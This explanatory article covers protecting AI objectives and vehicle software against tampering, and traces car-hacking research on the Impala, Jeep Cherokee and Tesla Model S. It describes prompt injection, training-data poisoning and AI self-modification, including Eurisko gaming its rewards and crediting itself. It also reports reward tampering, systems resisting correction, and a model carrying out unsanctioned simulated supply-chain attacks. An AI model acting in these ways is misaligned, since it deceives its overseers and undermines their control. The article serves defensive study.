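# Securing the integrity of an AI system's objectives against tampering

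## What it means to tamper with an AI system's objectives

The objective (or value specification) of an AI system is whatever in it determines what it tries to do and which limits it keeps. For example, a driver-assistance system holds a set distance from the car ahead, and a chatbot answers questions but declines those its operator has ruled out. Engineers may have written the objective as rules, or the system may have learned it in training. Control software turns the system's decisions into actions, or limits and stops those actions. Tampering is any change that someone makes to the objective or the control software without authorization. Defenders try to prevent such changes, detect those that get through, and restore the approved version.

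### Integrity

Computer security specialists aim to protect confidentiality, integrity and availability. *Identifying and Protecting Assets Against Ransomware and Other Destructive Events* (Cawthra, Ekstrom and colleagues, 2020) calls these the three pillars of information security. Confidentiality keeps information from people with no right to it, and availability keeps a system working when people need it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines integrity in its glossary as "guarding against improper information modification or destruction". The definition covers only improper changes, so a software change that the right person approved leaves integrity intact.

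A thief who copies a language model's weights (the numbers learned in training that determine how the model behaves) breaches confidentiality but leaves the original unchanged. Flooding a car's computers with network traffic until the car will not start attacks availability. Altering the number that sets how hard the car brakes attacks integrity, and the car may keep running with no outward sign of the change. Protecting one property can weaken another. A car computer that refuses to start when its software fails a check protects integrity but reduces availability, which is tolerable in a garage but dangerous on a motorway.

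Integrity also includes recovery. Schneier and Ottenheimer (2025), in *AI Agents Need Data Integrity*, count the undo button and the reboot as integrity features, since a reboot returns a computer to a known good state. Their broad definition covers accidental failures, such as the number overflow that destroyed the Ariane 5 rocket in 1996. A narrower definition that excludes such accidents is more useful for tampering, because the standard tools detect changes and cannot reveal a mistake that was there from the start.

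### Four tools

A hash is a short value computed from a file. Anyone who runs the same computation on the same file gets the same hash, and in practice changing even one character of the file gives a different one. A defender who recorded the hash of the approved software can therefore check whether the software has changed by computing the hash again and comparing the two. But an attacker who can replace the file can often replace the recorded hash as well.

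Digital signatures deal with that. NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023) specifies how they work. The signer keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key. To sign a file, the signer computes its hash and feeds the hash and the private key into a signing algorithm. The recipient computes the hash again and uses the public key to check the signature against it. According to NIST's project page *Digital Signatures*, a valid signature gives assurance that the claimed signer signed the information and that nobody modified it afterwards. This assurance depends on the private key staying secret, as the standard warns, because a thief who has the key can sign anything. A signature also doesn't tell the recipient whether the file was any good when the signer approved it.

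Hashes and signatures apply to files, but a defender also wants to know what software a remote machine is running, and a compromised machine can give a false answer. Attestation is a signed report, rooted in hardware, of the software a machine is running. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, describes the scheme for the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body. The machine (the "attester") produces evidence about itself. A "verifier" compares the evidence with reference values for approved software, and a "relying party" uses the result to decide whether to interact with the machine.

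The evidence builds up in layers as the machine starts. In an example from Birkholz and colleagues, code in read-only memory, which an attacker cannot easily alter, first measures the bootloader, the small program that loads the operating system. The bootloader then measures the core of the operating system before starting it. The design must prevent the bootloader from altering the first layer's record of it. An operator can cut off a machine that fails the check, restrict it or send it for repair. Birkholz and colleagues also describe a hardware timer that forces a reboot unless it regularly receives recent evidence that the machine is healthy. Measurements taken only at start-up would miss changes an attacker later makes in memory.

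The last tool is multi-party authorisation, an organisational rule under which a change takes effect only after two or more people or keys approve it. Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* describes a version in which no employee has standing access to critical systems, and each must ask a coworker for time-limited access and give a business reason. In May 2025 the company listed two-party authorisation for access to model weights among more than 100 controls in *Activating ASL3 Protections*. The stated aim was mainly to prevent theft, a breach of confidentiality, but the same rule protects integrity if it also covers replacing or editing the weights.

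### Where the objectives sit

A modern car's objective is spread across many small computers, called electronic control units (ECUs), so no single file contains it. These units control functions such as braking and locking. Each stores its own software, called firmware, along with parameters such as a maximum speed, a following distance, or the point at which emergency braking begins. Suppose one unit determines when the car should slow down and another applies the brakes. An attacker who rewrites the second unit's firmware changes what the car does without altering the first unit or its parameters.

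Checking one computer is therefore not enough. Birkholz and colleagues treat a large network router, which consists of several modules in one chassis, as a composite device. Its trustworthiness depends on an appraisal of every module, so they have a lead module collect the evidence from the others. A car is also a composite device in this sense, but its parts typically come from different companies, which complicates the appraisal.

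In a language model, the objective is stored in fewer places, but these differ more from one another. The system prompt, the standing instructions an operator gives the model before any user speaks, is ordinary text. Anyone with permission to edit it can change the model's conduct within minutes, and anyone who compares the old and new text can see what changed. Filters, separate programs that screen the model's inputs or outputs, are ordinary software and belong to the control software. A hash will show that the model's weights have changed, but a person cannot tell from the numbers what the change will do.

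An attacker can make a model behave as they want without touching the finished weights, by planting material in its training data (data poisoning). The developer trains on that material, computes a hash of the resulting weights and signs them in good faith. Every later check of the hash and signature then confirms that the model is the approved one, so protecting the weights has to begin with the training data, before there is a file to sign.

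### Who might tamper

Employees start with keys and access, so they are in some ways harder to plan for than the familiar outsider who breaks in over a network and starts with neither. A signature gives little protection against an employee who can both write a change and sign it, which is the main reason for multi-party authorisation.

Suppliers fall between the two. Schneier and Ottenheimer recount how Russian hackers got into the process that the software company SolarWinds used to package its products. The company then distributed the malicious code to 18,000 customers, including nine US federal agencies, and the intrusion went unnoticed for 14 months. The customers had installed what their supplier sent them. If a supplier signs a file at the end of a compromised process, the signature is valid even though the file is compromised.

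A machine's owner or maker may also tamper with it. A car's owner may want more engine power or fewer restrictions, and has unlimited time alone with the hardware. The maker holds all the keys, so signature checks offer no protection if it signs dishonest software. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) counts executives among the insiders who might subvert an AI model, and cites Volkswagen's emissions fraud as a precedent for power without accountability. Whether a change is made "without proper authority" is partly a legal question. Law and contract determine whether an owner may alter a car's speed limiter, or a maker may alter a sold car without telling anyone, and cryptography can then enforce the answer.

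Finally, an AI system may tamper with its own objective. The oldest example is Eurisko, a program that the computer scientist Douglas Lenat built in the late 1970s to make discoveries by revising its own rules. *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents* (Yampolskiy, 2014) recounts that Lenat would leave the program running overnight and often find it inactive in the morning. It had modified its rules so that making no errors counted as much as making new discoveries, and it could avoid errors by doing nothing. Eurisko also produced a rule that credited itself as an author of every highly rated rule, and so earned a high rating without contributing anything. As a remedy, Lenat separated the code that computed the reward from the code that Eurisko could modify, which is a form of access control.

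*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) later generalised the point, observing that any agent that is part of its environment and can act on it in enough ways could in principle change its own source code. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) adds that an agent trained to maximise a reward may have an incentive to alter the program that calculates it. A system that writes code for its developer might also interfere with the training of its successor. There is only indirect evidence that current models would do such things unprompted. In *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that this OpenAI model carried out simulated supply-chain attacks, which reach a target through software it relies on, more often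 than the company's earlier models did. These attacks were unauthorised tampering with software, though not with the model's own objective.

### Bad objectives and misleading inputs

Many AI failures look like tampering from the outside but have other causes. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from technology, circulated *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI*. The survey makes a useful distinction between verification (whether the builders built the system right), validity (whether they built the right system), security (whether unauthorised parties can manipulate it) and control (whether people can fix it once it is running).

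A badly chosen objective is a failure of validity. The survey borrows an example from a textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, in which a robot vacuum cleaner is told to clean up as much dirt as possible. Because it can empty its own container, it repeatedly dumps the dirt and cleans it up again. Nobody has tampered with the robot's objective, and signing it and locking it down would have preserved the mistake.

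Misleading inputs give a system false information about the world without changing the system itself. Schneier and Ottenheimer cite the example of the Boeing 737 MAX, on which faulty sensor data led an automated flight-control system to push the aircraft's nose down repeatedly. They put prompt injection in the same class. An attacker hides instructions in an email, document or web page, and an AI assistant that reads the text treats them as legitimate commands. The attack doesn't change the system prompt or the weights, so a hash comparison finds nothing wrong.

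The distinction between misleading an AI system and tampering with it is not always clear, however. If hidden text induces an assistant to edit its own stored instructions, the misleading input has become tampering because the change outlasts the conversation. Poisoned training data also becomes tampering, since it starts as an input and shapes the objective that remains after training. A practical test is whether the system is still changed after the input is gone.

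### Protection that leaves room for correction

One could stop nearly all tampering with an objective by making it impossible to change, for instance by fixing it permanently in a chip, but then the maker could not repair an error like the vacuum cleaner's. The 2015 survey notes that writing a correct specification can be harder than writing correct code, so a maker should expect to find errors after release and will need a way to fix them. An attacker will try to use any route by which the maker can correct the system, so most of the work of protecting objectives consists of distinguishing the maker's corrections from an attacker's changes.

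Another idea is to rely on the system to protect its own objectives. Yampolskiy collects arguments from several researchers who expect a sufficiently rational machine to do this, because it would judge any proposed change by its current goals. Eliezer Yudkowsky gives the example of Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people because he does not want people killed. Steve Omohundro makes a similar case with a chess machine that could raise its count of games won by editing the counter. If the machine correctly represents what winning is, it will leave the counter alone because the edit wins no games.

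Yampolskiy doubts that machines can reliably predict the effects of modifying themselves. He argues that even at 99% accuracy, one self-modification in a hundred would be a mistake, so a machine making trillions of decisions a second would go wrong immediately. The calculation does not justify that conclusion, because few of those decisions need to involve self-modification, but the worry about rare errors with lasting effects is sound.

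Even if the predictions were perfect, the reasoning that leads the machine to refuse an attacker's change would also lead it to refuse its maker's correction, since both would turn it away from its present goal. According to the survey, a system that picks the actions best suited to completing its task would rationally avoid being shut down, repurposed or substantially altered. Researchers call systems that do not behave this way "corrigible". A system that guards its goals against the people entitled to correct them is not secure in the sense that matters here, because integrity means preventing only unauthorised changes.

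The survey calls for systems whose goals stay stable as they improve themselves and that also accept correction. These requirements are compatible only if the decision about who may change the objective lies outside the objective, with people who hold keys and are accountable for using them. Whether a highly capable system would leave that arrangement alone is an open question. Stuart Armstrong proposes adjusting the reward so that the system is indifferent to having its goals modified. Yampolskiy objects that a system could get around this indirectly or through third parties.

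### The statements of 2014 and 2015

Yampolskiy's paper treats the integrity of the reward function as a problem in its own right, but mostly considers machines that tamper with their own reward functions. It discusses outside attackers only in the conclusion, using the example of an enemy who reprograms military robots by hacking or with a virus, or captures and rewires them. Yampolskiy concludes that defenders must be able to detect changes to a machine's reward function, whether someone forced them or the machine made them. Yampolskiy suggests doing this through behavioural profiling, which means watching for behaviour inconsistent with the machine's record, but does not test the method.

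The survey's long-term security section covers both threats, proposing that defenders guard against attacks from "within" a system as well as from outside. It suggests alarms that go off when an AI modifies its own software beyond set limits, but warns that an AI with access to the alarm's source code could find a way around it. It also proposes requiring more than one authorised person for certain critical decisions, and asks how a two-person login could verify that both people are human. The survey offered these ideas as research questions, but they reached a wide audience. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015) set out the same four areas and was the basis for an open letter with over 8,000 signatures.

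### Why cars are a useful comparison

The survey names automated vehicles as a test-bed for techniques that hand control between machine and human, and they are at least as useful for studying tampering. A car combines software from many suppliers, is used for years by an owner whom its maker cannot supervise, and needs corrections long after it leaves the factory. Tampering with it can kill people. Cars also have a public record of attacks and responses that AI systems mostly lack. Researchers took over real vehicles, including a Jeep Cherokee in 2015, and published what they had gained access to. Manufacturers then had to repair the faults, engineers designed better update systems, and regulators wrote rules.

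The comparison with brake firmware is closest for storage and delivery, where a file of weights needs much the same protection as a file of firmware. It is weaker for training, because engineers wrote the firmware and can, with effort, review it line by line to see what it will do. Nobody can yet review a large model's weights that way, so a developer can verify that a model is the approved one without knowing everything it will do.

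## The first experiments on a car's internal network, 2010 and 2011

A team from the University of Washington and the University of California San Diego published the first comprehensive experiments on tampering with a complete production car. According to UC San Diego's *Computer Scientists Win Test of Time Award* (2020), the team's leaders, Tadayoshi Kohno and Stefan Savage, had the idea after seeing an advertisement for OnStar, a General Motors (GM) service that links a car to the cellular network.

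The team wrote two papers. In *Experimental Security Analysis of a Modern Automobile* (2010), Karl Koscher, Alexei Czeskis and colleagues assumed an attacker already connected to the car's wiring. In *Comprehensive Experimental Analyses of Automotive Attack Surfaces* (2011), Checkoway, McCoy and colleagues looked for ways to break in from outside. Neither paper named the car, but White identifies it as a 2009 Chevrolet Impala in *Allen School and UCSD teams earn Test of Time award* (2025).

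### Control from inside

Each university bought an Impala. Manufacturers generally don't publish what the messages between a car's electronic control units mean, so the researchers had to work it out themselves. They tested single units on a bench, then a parked car, and finally a car at speed on a disused runway.

The researchers controlled the lights, locks, wipers, engine and brakes from the internal network. They could apply or release individual brakes whatever the driver did with the pedal, and make the speedometer show a false speed. White also reports that they accidentally left the horn permanently on.

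The brake result puzzled GM. In UC San Diego's *Computer Scientists Honored for Their Work Discovering That Cars Are Vulnerable* (2021), Savage recalls the company replying that nothing could make the brake controller turn off the brakes. But the controller had a test mode that let the team release the brake pressure or hold it at full. Savage said GM's engineers knew how the system was supposed to work, while the researchers knew only what the car did. Checking the car against its specification would probably have missed the problem, because a specification also describes how the system is supposed to work.

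The team also replaced software in some control units so their changes persisted. In one experiment, they put code in the telematics unit, which handles the car's cellular connection, and had it erase all trace of itself after a crash. An investigator who later compared the unit's software with the approved version would have found no difference.

Critics objected that an attacker who could plug into the car could just as easily cut the brake lines. Checkoway and colleagues called this criticism justified and ran their 2011 study in response.

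### Why the network allowed it

The control units in a car exchange messages over the CAN (Controller Area Network) bus, which is both shared wiring and a message format. Under Bosch's *CAN Specification* (1991), any unit may send when the bus is free, and every unit receives every message. A message begins with an identifier that describes its content, such as "vehicle speed", but has no field that proves who sent it. Each unit uses the identifier to determine whether to act on the message.

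*Exploring Controller Area Networks* (Foster and Koscher, 2015) describes a car in which the anti-lock braking unit broadcasts the speed. The speedometer displays it, the engine controller uses it for cruise control, and the radio uses it to adjust the volume. If another unit sends a false speed under the same identifier, the receivers cannot distinguish it from the real one.

The identifier also sets priority. When two units start sending at once, the message with the lower number goes through and the other unit waits. This gets urgent messages through quickly without a central controller, but a unit that keeps sending them can crowd out other messages.

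In *CAN, a Ten Years' Anniversarial Review*, Kiencke and Kytölä (1996) recount that Bosch wanted to connect a car's engine control, automatic transmission and anti-skid brakes. As these units needed to exchange more information, separate wiring between them became impractical, and a central computer would have been expensive and a single point of failure. The communication hardware also had to cost about a tenth as much as equivalent factory-automation hardware and work amid electromagnetic noise. Their account does not mention attackers, although Kiencke was one of CAN's inventors.

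The measures listed in Bosch's specification are for catching errors, though Bosch claims "a very high level of security". Each message carries a 15-bit checksum, and the combined checks detect up to five randomly placed wrong bits. Units that keep failing switch themselves off. These measures protect well against noise and broken parts but do almost nothing against tampering, because computing a checksum requires no secret, so anyone who composes a false message can attach a correct checksum.

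All this assumed that a unit on the bus might break, but that nobody would use one to send false messages. That was reasonable when cars had no outside connections and anyone near enough to touch the wiring could also reach the brakes. Bosch lists as a benefit that a unit can be added without changing any of the others, but this is safe only if the owner or maker adds it.

Most cars have several CAN buses. Industry experts told the team that manufacturers usually separate them for bandwidth and ease of integration, though the team had first supposed that GM separated the Impala's for security. A few units were connected to more than one bus, and an attacker on either side could reprogram them, so compromising a single unit, even the CD player, was enough to compromise the whole car.

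### Ways in from outside

For the 2011 study, Checkoway and colleagues extracted the software from several of the Impala's units and searched it for weaknesses. They grouped the possible routes of attack by how close the attacker must come to the car: long-range radio, short-range radio, and indirect physical access, where someone else unknowingly brings the attack to the car. They found a working route in every group, and each gave them complete control over the car's systems.

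The missing protections were mostly ordinary. A diagnostic tool that dealers plug into cars accepted commands from any computer on the workshop's network without authentication. Once compromised, it could infect other tools and every car it serviced. The CD player still had an old update function, which GM apparently did not know about, that could install new firmware from a disc. The Bluetooth system answered pairing requests even when the driver had not asked to pair a phone. The telematics unit checked callers' identities, but errors in the check let the team get past it. The software in several of these components also failed to check the length of incoming data, a well-known programming error that can let an outsider run code.

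The team then tested what an attacker could do with such access. They put software on two cars more than 1,000 miles apart and made both chime with a single command over the internet. They also recorded conversations in the cabin. In a staged theft, they unlocked the doors and started the engine remotely, and an accomplice without a key drove the car forwards and backwards. The researchers thought theft and surveillance were more realistic motives than mass sabotage, and knew of no attacks by criminals at the time. They tested only one model, so they could not determine how many others had the same faults.

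Their explanation for the faults applies more widely. Virtually all the vulnerabilities lay where code from one organisation met code from another. In the telematics unit, for instance, the bought-in modem software was sound, but the code connecting it to the rest of the unit relied on wrong assumptions about it. Carmakers bought software as they bought mechanical parts, by issuing a specification and accepting a finished component, and often had no access to the source code. Each supplier tested its own part, but the carmaker had few ways to check how the parts worked together.

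Checkoway and colleagues recommended closing connections the car did not need to accept, writing code more carefully, removing unused programs and securing software updates. They acknowledged that none of this was new. They thought the main reason manufacturers had not taken these steps was that nobody had been attacking cars.

### GM's repair took nearly five years

The 2011 paper says that many of the vulnerabilities "have or will soon be addressed", but cars already on the road stayed vulnerable for years. In September 2015 WIRED reported that the team had told GM and the US road safety regulator about the attack in spring 2010, and that GM took until early 2015 to protect its vehicles fully. Stephen Checkoway estimated that several million vulnerable cars had remained in use.

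GM fixed the flaws in later versions of OnStar, but for existing cars it first tried to block the attack in the cellular network. In 2011 it had the operator, Verizon, stop OnStar units from connecting to any server that GM had not approved. The researchers found that the block failed about once in every 10 or 12 restarts of the car, and they told GM. GM adjusted it, but the team repeated the attack for a television documentary in 2012 and again in late 2014. The vulnerable software was still in the car throughout, so the car's protection depended on the network block.

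The repair that worked was an over-the-air update, new software sent to the car by radio, which GM began sending in November 2014. The researchers had believed that each car would have to visit a dealer, and GM's head of product cybersecurity, Jeff Massimilla, told WIRED that the system "was not necessarily designed" for such updates. He also conceded that GM had not been organised to deal with the problem in 2010. The University of Washington's computer science department (UW CSE, 2015) likewise attributed the delay more to an unprepared industry than to negligence. GM had issued no recall over OnStar security by mid-2015, according to Fox News' *Is OnStar still susceptible to remote hack attacks*.

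The researchers' decision to keep the car's identity secret is debatable. Savage argued that publicity in 2010 could have helped criminals rebuild the attack while GM had no way to protect drivers. But the secrecy spared GM public pressure, and by 2015 Savage said he might choose differently with a new flaw.

The wider response was also slow. GM appointed a vice president of product security, and the US regulator set up a division for the safety of electronic systems. UC San Diego's 2021 article says that SAE, the automotive engineers' standards body, "quickly" issued the first cybersecurity standards. But *Secure Automotive Software* dates SAE's J3061 guidance to early 2016 and describes it as high-level and mainly about processes. In 2020, a decade after the first experiments, Koscher said that lessons from the work had reached new vehicle platforms "just now rolling off the assembly line".

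### Gateways between networks

A gateway joins two networks and forwards only selected messages. If the radio is on one side and the brakes are on the other, the gateway can let the radio receive the car's speed but discard any brake command from the radio's side. An attacker who takes over the radio must then also defeat the gateway to control the brakes.

Complete separation is rarely possible, because many features depend on messages between networks. Foster and Koscher give the example of an airbag controller that signals the engine controller to shut off the fuel pump after a crash. If a gateway must forward a certain kind of message, an attacker can send a false one through it. A gateway also doesn't stop a hostile device connected on the protected side.

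The gateway's own firmware also needs protection. Checkoway and colleagues recommended that a unit connected to several networks accept new firmware only from the network least exposed to the outside. The Jeep Cherokee that researchers took over in 2015 had a chip between its radio and the CAN bus, but they rewrote the chip's firmware.

### Message authentication and what it costs

Message authentication supplies the proof of origin that CAN lacks. The sender and receiver share a secret key, which the sender uses to compute a short tag from the message and a counter. The receiver repeats the computation and rejects the message if the tags differ. The counter stops an attacker from recording a genuine message and resending it later. Digital signatures would also work in principle, but a common signature length is 512 bits, which would fill eight CAN messages.

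Even a short tag is expensive on an old network. A classic CAN message holds at most 64 bits of data. A 24-bit tag and an 8-bit counter, the lengths in one standard profile from the car-software consortium AUTOSAR, take up 32 of them:

64 − (24 + 8) = 32 bits left for data.

A message that used all 64 data bits must now become two messages. Bosch's format adds at least 44 bits of identifier, checksum and other framing to each full message, so one takes at least 108 bits and two take at least 216. At 500,000 bits per second, the bus speed in the first Mercedes with CAN, transmission time rises from about 0.22 to 0.43 milliseconds. If full messages already keep the bus busy more than half the time, the authenticated versions will not fit. Messages with 32 bits of data or fewer can stay single, although they get longer.

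A 24-bit tag has 2²⁴ = 16,777,216 possible values, so a blind guess succeeds about once in 16.8 million tries. A bus running at 500,000 bits per second can carry roughly 4,600 full messages a second, and an attacker who filled it with guesses would succeed about once an hour on average. The flood would be obvious, so the receiving unit should count failed tags and respond long before an hour has passed. Each successful guess would get only one message accepted.

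An eight-bit counter repeats after 256 messages, or every 2.56 seconds at 100 messages a second. The units therefore keep a longer counter in memory, use all of it to compute the tag, and send only its last eight bits. They also need a way to agree on the counter again after one of them restarts.

Authentication will not help if the attacker has taken over a unit that holds the key, because that unit can attach a valid tag to a false message. CAN messages often have several receivers, and if they all share the sender's key, any of them can imitate the sender. Authentication also does not stop a unit from flooding the bus with high-priority messages.

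Authentication is much easier to design into a new platform than to add to a car already on the road, where bandwidth may be the smaller problem. Every unit that reads a changed message needs new software and a key, and a carmaker that lacks the source code has to get the changes from several suppliers. The newer CAN FD format allows up to 64 bytes of data, which leaves room for the tag, but older CAN controllers cannot read it.

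### Intrusion detection

An intrusion detection system monitors the bus for messages that do not fit the normal pattern, such as messages that arrive too often. It can work on an existing network without changes to the message format. It has a good chance of detecting an attacker who imitates a unit that is still sending, because the real and false messages both appear on the bus.

Detection rates in research are high. Georgia Tech reports that ERACAN, a 2024 system, detected all conventional attacks and 99.7% of those in a more demanding set. But attackers can change their methods once they know what a detector looks for. If a compromised unit sends its usual messages at the usual rate, with slightly false values, the attack may be hard to detect.

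False alarms matter as much as missed attacks. If a bus carries 1,000 messages a second and the detector wrongly flags one in a million, it raises a false alarm about every 17 minutes of driving. A security team can investigate a false alarm on an office network, but a car that blocks a genuine brake message may cause a crash. Without a safe automatic response, the detector is mainly useful for warning the manufacturer and working out later what happened.

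### Locks on diagnostic and reprogramming functions

Mechanics need to test and reprogram control units, and US law requires a diagnostic port in every car. Diagnostic functions can do things that ordinary messages cannot. Foster and Koscher note, for example, that no ordinary message lets another unit disable the brakes completely, which is why the test mode was so important in the Impala.

Many units lock their sensitive functions until the tool correctly answers a challenge from the unit. Foster and Koscher found that these locks were often weak, with keys short enough to guess or answers computed by a very simple rule, and that some units did not restrict reprogramming at all. A strong lock would have kept the team out of the brake test mode and stopped them from installing their own firmware, but it would not have stopped false speed readings, because those are ordinary messages.

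A lock also has to let legitimate mechanics in, so a stolen dealer tool or password may open it. Reprogramming is safer if the unit also checks a digital signature on the new firmware. A unit can refuse dangerous tests while the car is moving, whoever asks for them. The brake unit measures speed itself, but other units would have to rely on a speed reading from the bus, which the attacker may control.

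These defences cover different gaps, and a car needs more than one. *Lessons Learned from Hacking a Car* argues that the industry needs thorough use of separated networks, verified code and anomaly detection rather than new ideas. That seems right about the technical methods, but it leaves out how hard it is to get dozens of suppliers to apply them together.

### Thefts and the spread of authentication

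Criminals have since used the CAN bus to steal cars. In 2022 thieves in London took a Toyota RAV4 belonging to Ian Tabor, a car security researcher. Ken Tindell, an engineer who investigated the case with Tabor, concluded in *CAN Injection* (2023) that the thieves had used a purpose-built device to send false messages on the car's internal network. The 2021 RAV4 automatically trusted messages from other units on the bus, a weakness listed in the US National Vulnerability Database. These thefts weaken the objection about cutting brake lines, since a thief with physical access wants a car that still works.

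By 2026 only some production cars used message authentication, and its use could vary even within one model line. In 2024 the security researcher Willem Melching described how the RAV4 Prime, the plug-in hybrid version of the same car and model year, used AUTOSAR's authentication scheme. Melching had also extracted the secret keys from one of its control units, so the scheme's security depended on how well the keys were protected. Cars sold without authentication will stay on the road for many years, and few are likely to have it added, given that GM needed almost five years to repair the software in a single unit.

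## Remote takeovers of the Jeep Cherokee and Tesla Model S, and the repairs

In July 2015, security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek interfered with a Jeep Cherokee over the cellular network while WIRED reporter Andy Greenberg drove it in traffic. They disabled the transmission, and Greenberg had to stop and restart the car before it worked normally again. Within days Fiat Chrysler, the Jeep's maker, recalled 1.4 million vehicles.

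The 2011 study of the Chevrolet Impala had already shown that outsiders could control a car from a distance, but many carmakers remained unconvinced. In 2013 Miller and Valasek plugged a laptop into a Toyota Prius and a Ford Escape and made the cars brake suddenly and steer towards oncoming traffic. In Scientific American's *Recall Shows That a Hack Attack on Car Controls Is a Credible Threat*, Miller recalls that manufacturers "blew us off" because the attack required physical access, so the pair set out to attack a car remotely. They chose an unmodified 2014 Jeep and published the technical account in *Remote Exploitation of an Unaltered Passenger Vehicle* (Valasek and Miller, 2015).

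### The missing protections in the Jeep

The Jeep's head unit, the computer behind the dashboard screen, ran the radio and navigation and connected to Sprint's cellular network. According to the CERT Coordination Center's *Fiat Chrysler Automobiles UConnect allows a vehicle to be remotely controlled* (2015), some of these units ran programs that accepted connections from other devices on that network. A car has little need to accept connections from unknown devices, so either the head unit or the carrier should have blocked them.

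A flaw in the head unit then let the researchers take it over. Miller later wrote in *Lessons Learned from Hacking a Car* that they could do this to any of the 1.4 million vehicles, anywhere in the United States, if it was switched on. The driver did not have to click on anything and would have noticed almost nothing.

The compromised head unit could not send messages directly to the brakes or steering, because a gateway chip stood between it and the car's internal network. But the chip accepted new firmware without checking where it came from, so the researchers installed a version that forwarded whatever messages they wanted. Miller considers this the most instructive failure. He doubts that he and Valasek would have carried on if the chip had verified its firmware. They would probably have shown only that they could take over the head unit.

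Once past the gateway, the researchers could imitate other control units, since a CAN message carries no proof of who sent it. According to the FBI's *Motor Vehicles Increasingly Vulnerable to Remote Exploits*, a 2016 warning issued jointly with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the researchers could, at any speed, operate the door locks, turn signals, radio and ventilation, and falsify the engine-speed display. At 5 to 10 miles per hour they could also shut down the engine, disable the brakes and interfere with the steering. At the time of the WIRED article, the steering attack worked only in reverse. Miller's later summary mentions steering and braking "at speed", which fits the researchers' 2016 experiments better than the original remote attack.

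The Jeep also could not detect attacks. Miller and Valasek attacked it successfully hundreds of times and reprogrammed its control units tens of times, yet it never sent Chrysler a report of a problem or took any significant defensive action. The attack left almost no forensic evidence, which makes it harder to assess Fiat Chrysler's statement that it knew of no real-world hack of its vehicles.

Miller suggests that a car under attack could warn the driver and switch off advanced features that are especially easy to misuse. This is more practical than blocking suspicious brake messages, because after a false alarm the driver would lose automatic parking for the rest of the journey but could still stop the car.

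### The network block and the recall

Miller says the researchers first contacted Fiat Chrysler in October 2014 and told the company they planned to present their work at the Black Hat security conference the following August. Fiat Chrysler may have known of the problem earlier. Scientific American cites reports that the company's filings with regulators dated its knowledge of a potential flaw to January 2014.

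WIRED's article appeared on 21 July 2015. Two days later, Fiat Chrysler had a block within the cellular network that cut off remote access to the affected systems. The block protected every car on the network at once, and owners didn't have to do anything.

The block did not change the software in the cars, however. An attacker within about 100 feet could still try to get in through the Wi-Fi hotspot if the owner had turned it on. According to the FBI notice, the recall remained necessary because of such short-range weaknesses. GM had relied on a similar block for its OnStar cars, and the researchers in that case repeatedly got past it.

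NHTSA judged the flaw an unreasonable risk to safety mainly because it gave access to critical controls, it affected a huge number of vehicles, and the researchers were about to publish most of their work. The recall covered Ram, Dodge, Chrysler and Jeep models from 2013 to 2015. Among other changes, the update blocked the connections that the head unit had been accepting from the mobile network.

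Fiat Chrysler could not send the update directly to the cars, so it posted USB drives for owners to plug into their vehicles. Owners could also download the file or have a dealer install it. A recall like this depends on owners to act, so some cars are likely to stay unrepaired.

Mailing software to drivers also creates an opportunity for tampering. The FBI warned that criminals could send out USB drives containing a malicious version, or emails that led owners to one. It advised owners to confirm the recall on official websites and to go to a dealer if they were uneasy. This advice is reasonable, but it relies on owners to check the software, and they are the least able to do it. A car that checks a digital signature before installing anything can reject a forged update even if the owner has been fooled.

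The CERT Coordination Center called software updates "a necessary but insufficient defensive activity". It urged manufacturers to assume that attackers are skilled and well funded. It also urged them to isolate safety-critical systems from entertainment, diagnostics and remote communications, or to strictly limit access between them.

### The 2016 follow-up

A year later Miller and Valasek hacked the same model of Jeep again and gained much more control. Engadget's *Jeep hackers return to take over your steering wheel* reports that they could apply the parking brake, interfere with the cruise control and turn the steering wheel 180 degrees while the car was moving.

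The researchers did this with a laptop plugged into the diagnostic port of a Jeep without the recall update. They also had to install their own firmware to disable some of the car's safety checks. Fiat Chrysler replied that the researchers had found no new way to attack its vehicles remotely, and that the attack was highly unlikely to work on a car with current software.

The company was right that this posed little immediate danger to drivers, but the experiment also showed that the safety checks were only as secure as the firmware that contained them. An attacker who can replace a control unit's firmware can remove the check that blocks dangerous commands at high speed. Both the control units and the gateway therefore need signature checks.

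The need for physical access also protects cars less than it seems to, because some insurers and other companies supply devices that plug into the diagnostic port and connect to the cellular network. An attacker who compromises one of these devices gains a connection to the port without entering the car, a risk that both the FBI and Engadget raise. That connection may not have been enough for the 2016 attack, since the researchers had first altered the car's firmware.

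### The Tesla Model S

In 2016, Keen Security Lab, a research group at the Chinese company Tencent, took over a Tesla Model S in a similar way. It compromised the head unit, then reprogrammed the gateway between that unit and the rest of the car. As in the Jeep, the gateway did not verify the code it received.

Tesla said at the time that it had sent an over-the-air update to its cars within ten days of receiving Keen's report. It also pointed out that the attack worked only if the driver used the car's web browser while connected to a malicious Wi-Fi hotspot. This made it harder to carry out at scale than the Jeep attack, which required nothing from the driver.

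Tesla also introduced code signing for the gateway, according to *Lessons Learned from Hacking a Car*. With code signing, the gateway accepts only firmware that carries Tesla's digital signature, which an attacker who controls the head unit cannot produce.

A code-signing check can contain mistakes. In 2017 Keen reported that it had used newly found flaws to bypass Tesla's code signing and reach the internal network again. Tesla again repaired the flaws over the air.

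The repairs in the two cases worked at different points:

| Repair | What it closed | What remained | How it reached the cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jeep network block, 2015 | Remote access over the cellular network | Short-range access, and the flawed software in the car | Through the carrier's network, with no action by owners |
| Jeep recall update, 2015 | Connections the head unit should not have accepted | Control units that trusted any message on the internal network | By USB drive, download or dealer visit |
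| Tesla updates, 2016 | The flaws Keen had reported, and unsigned firmware for the gateway | Possible new flaws, including in the signature check | Over the air |

Closing a connection protects a car until someone finds another way into the head unit. A working signature check on the gateway limits the damage from any takeover of the head unit, even one that uses an undiscovered flaw. Neither the CERT note nor the FBI notice mentions such a check among the changes in the Jeep update, though the manufacturer may have added one without announcing it.

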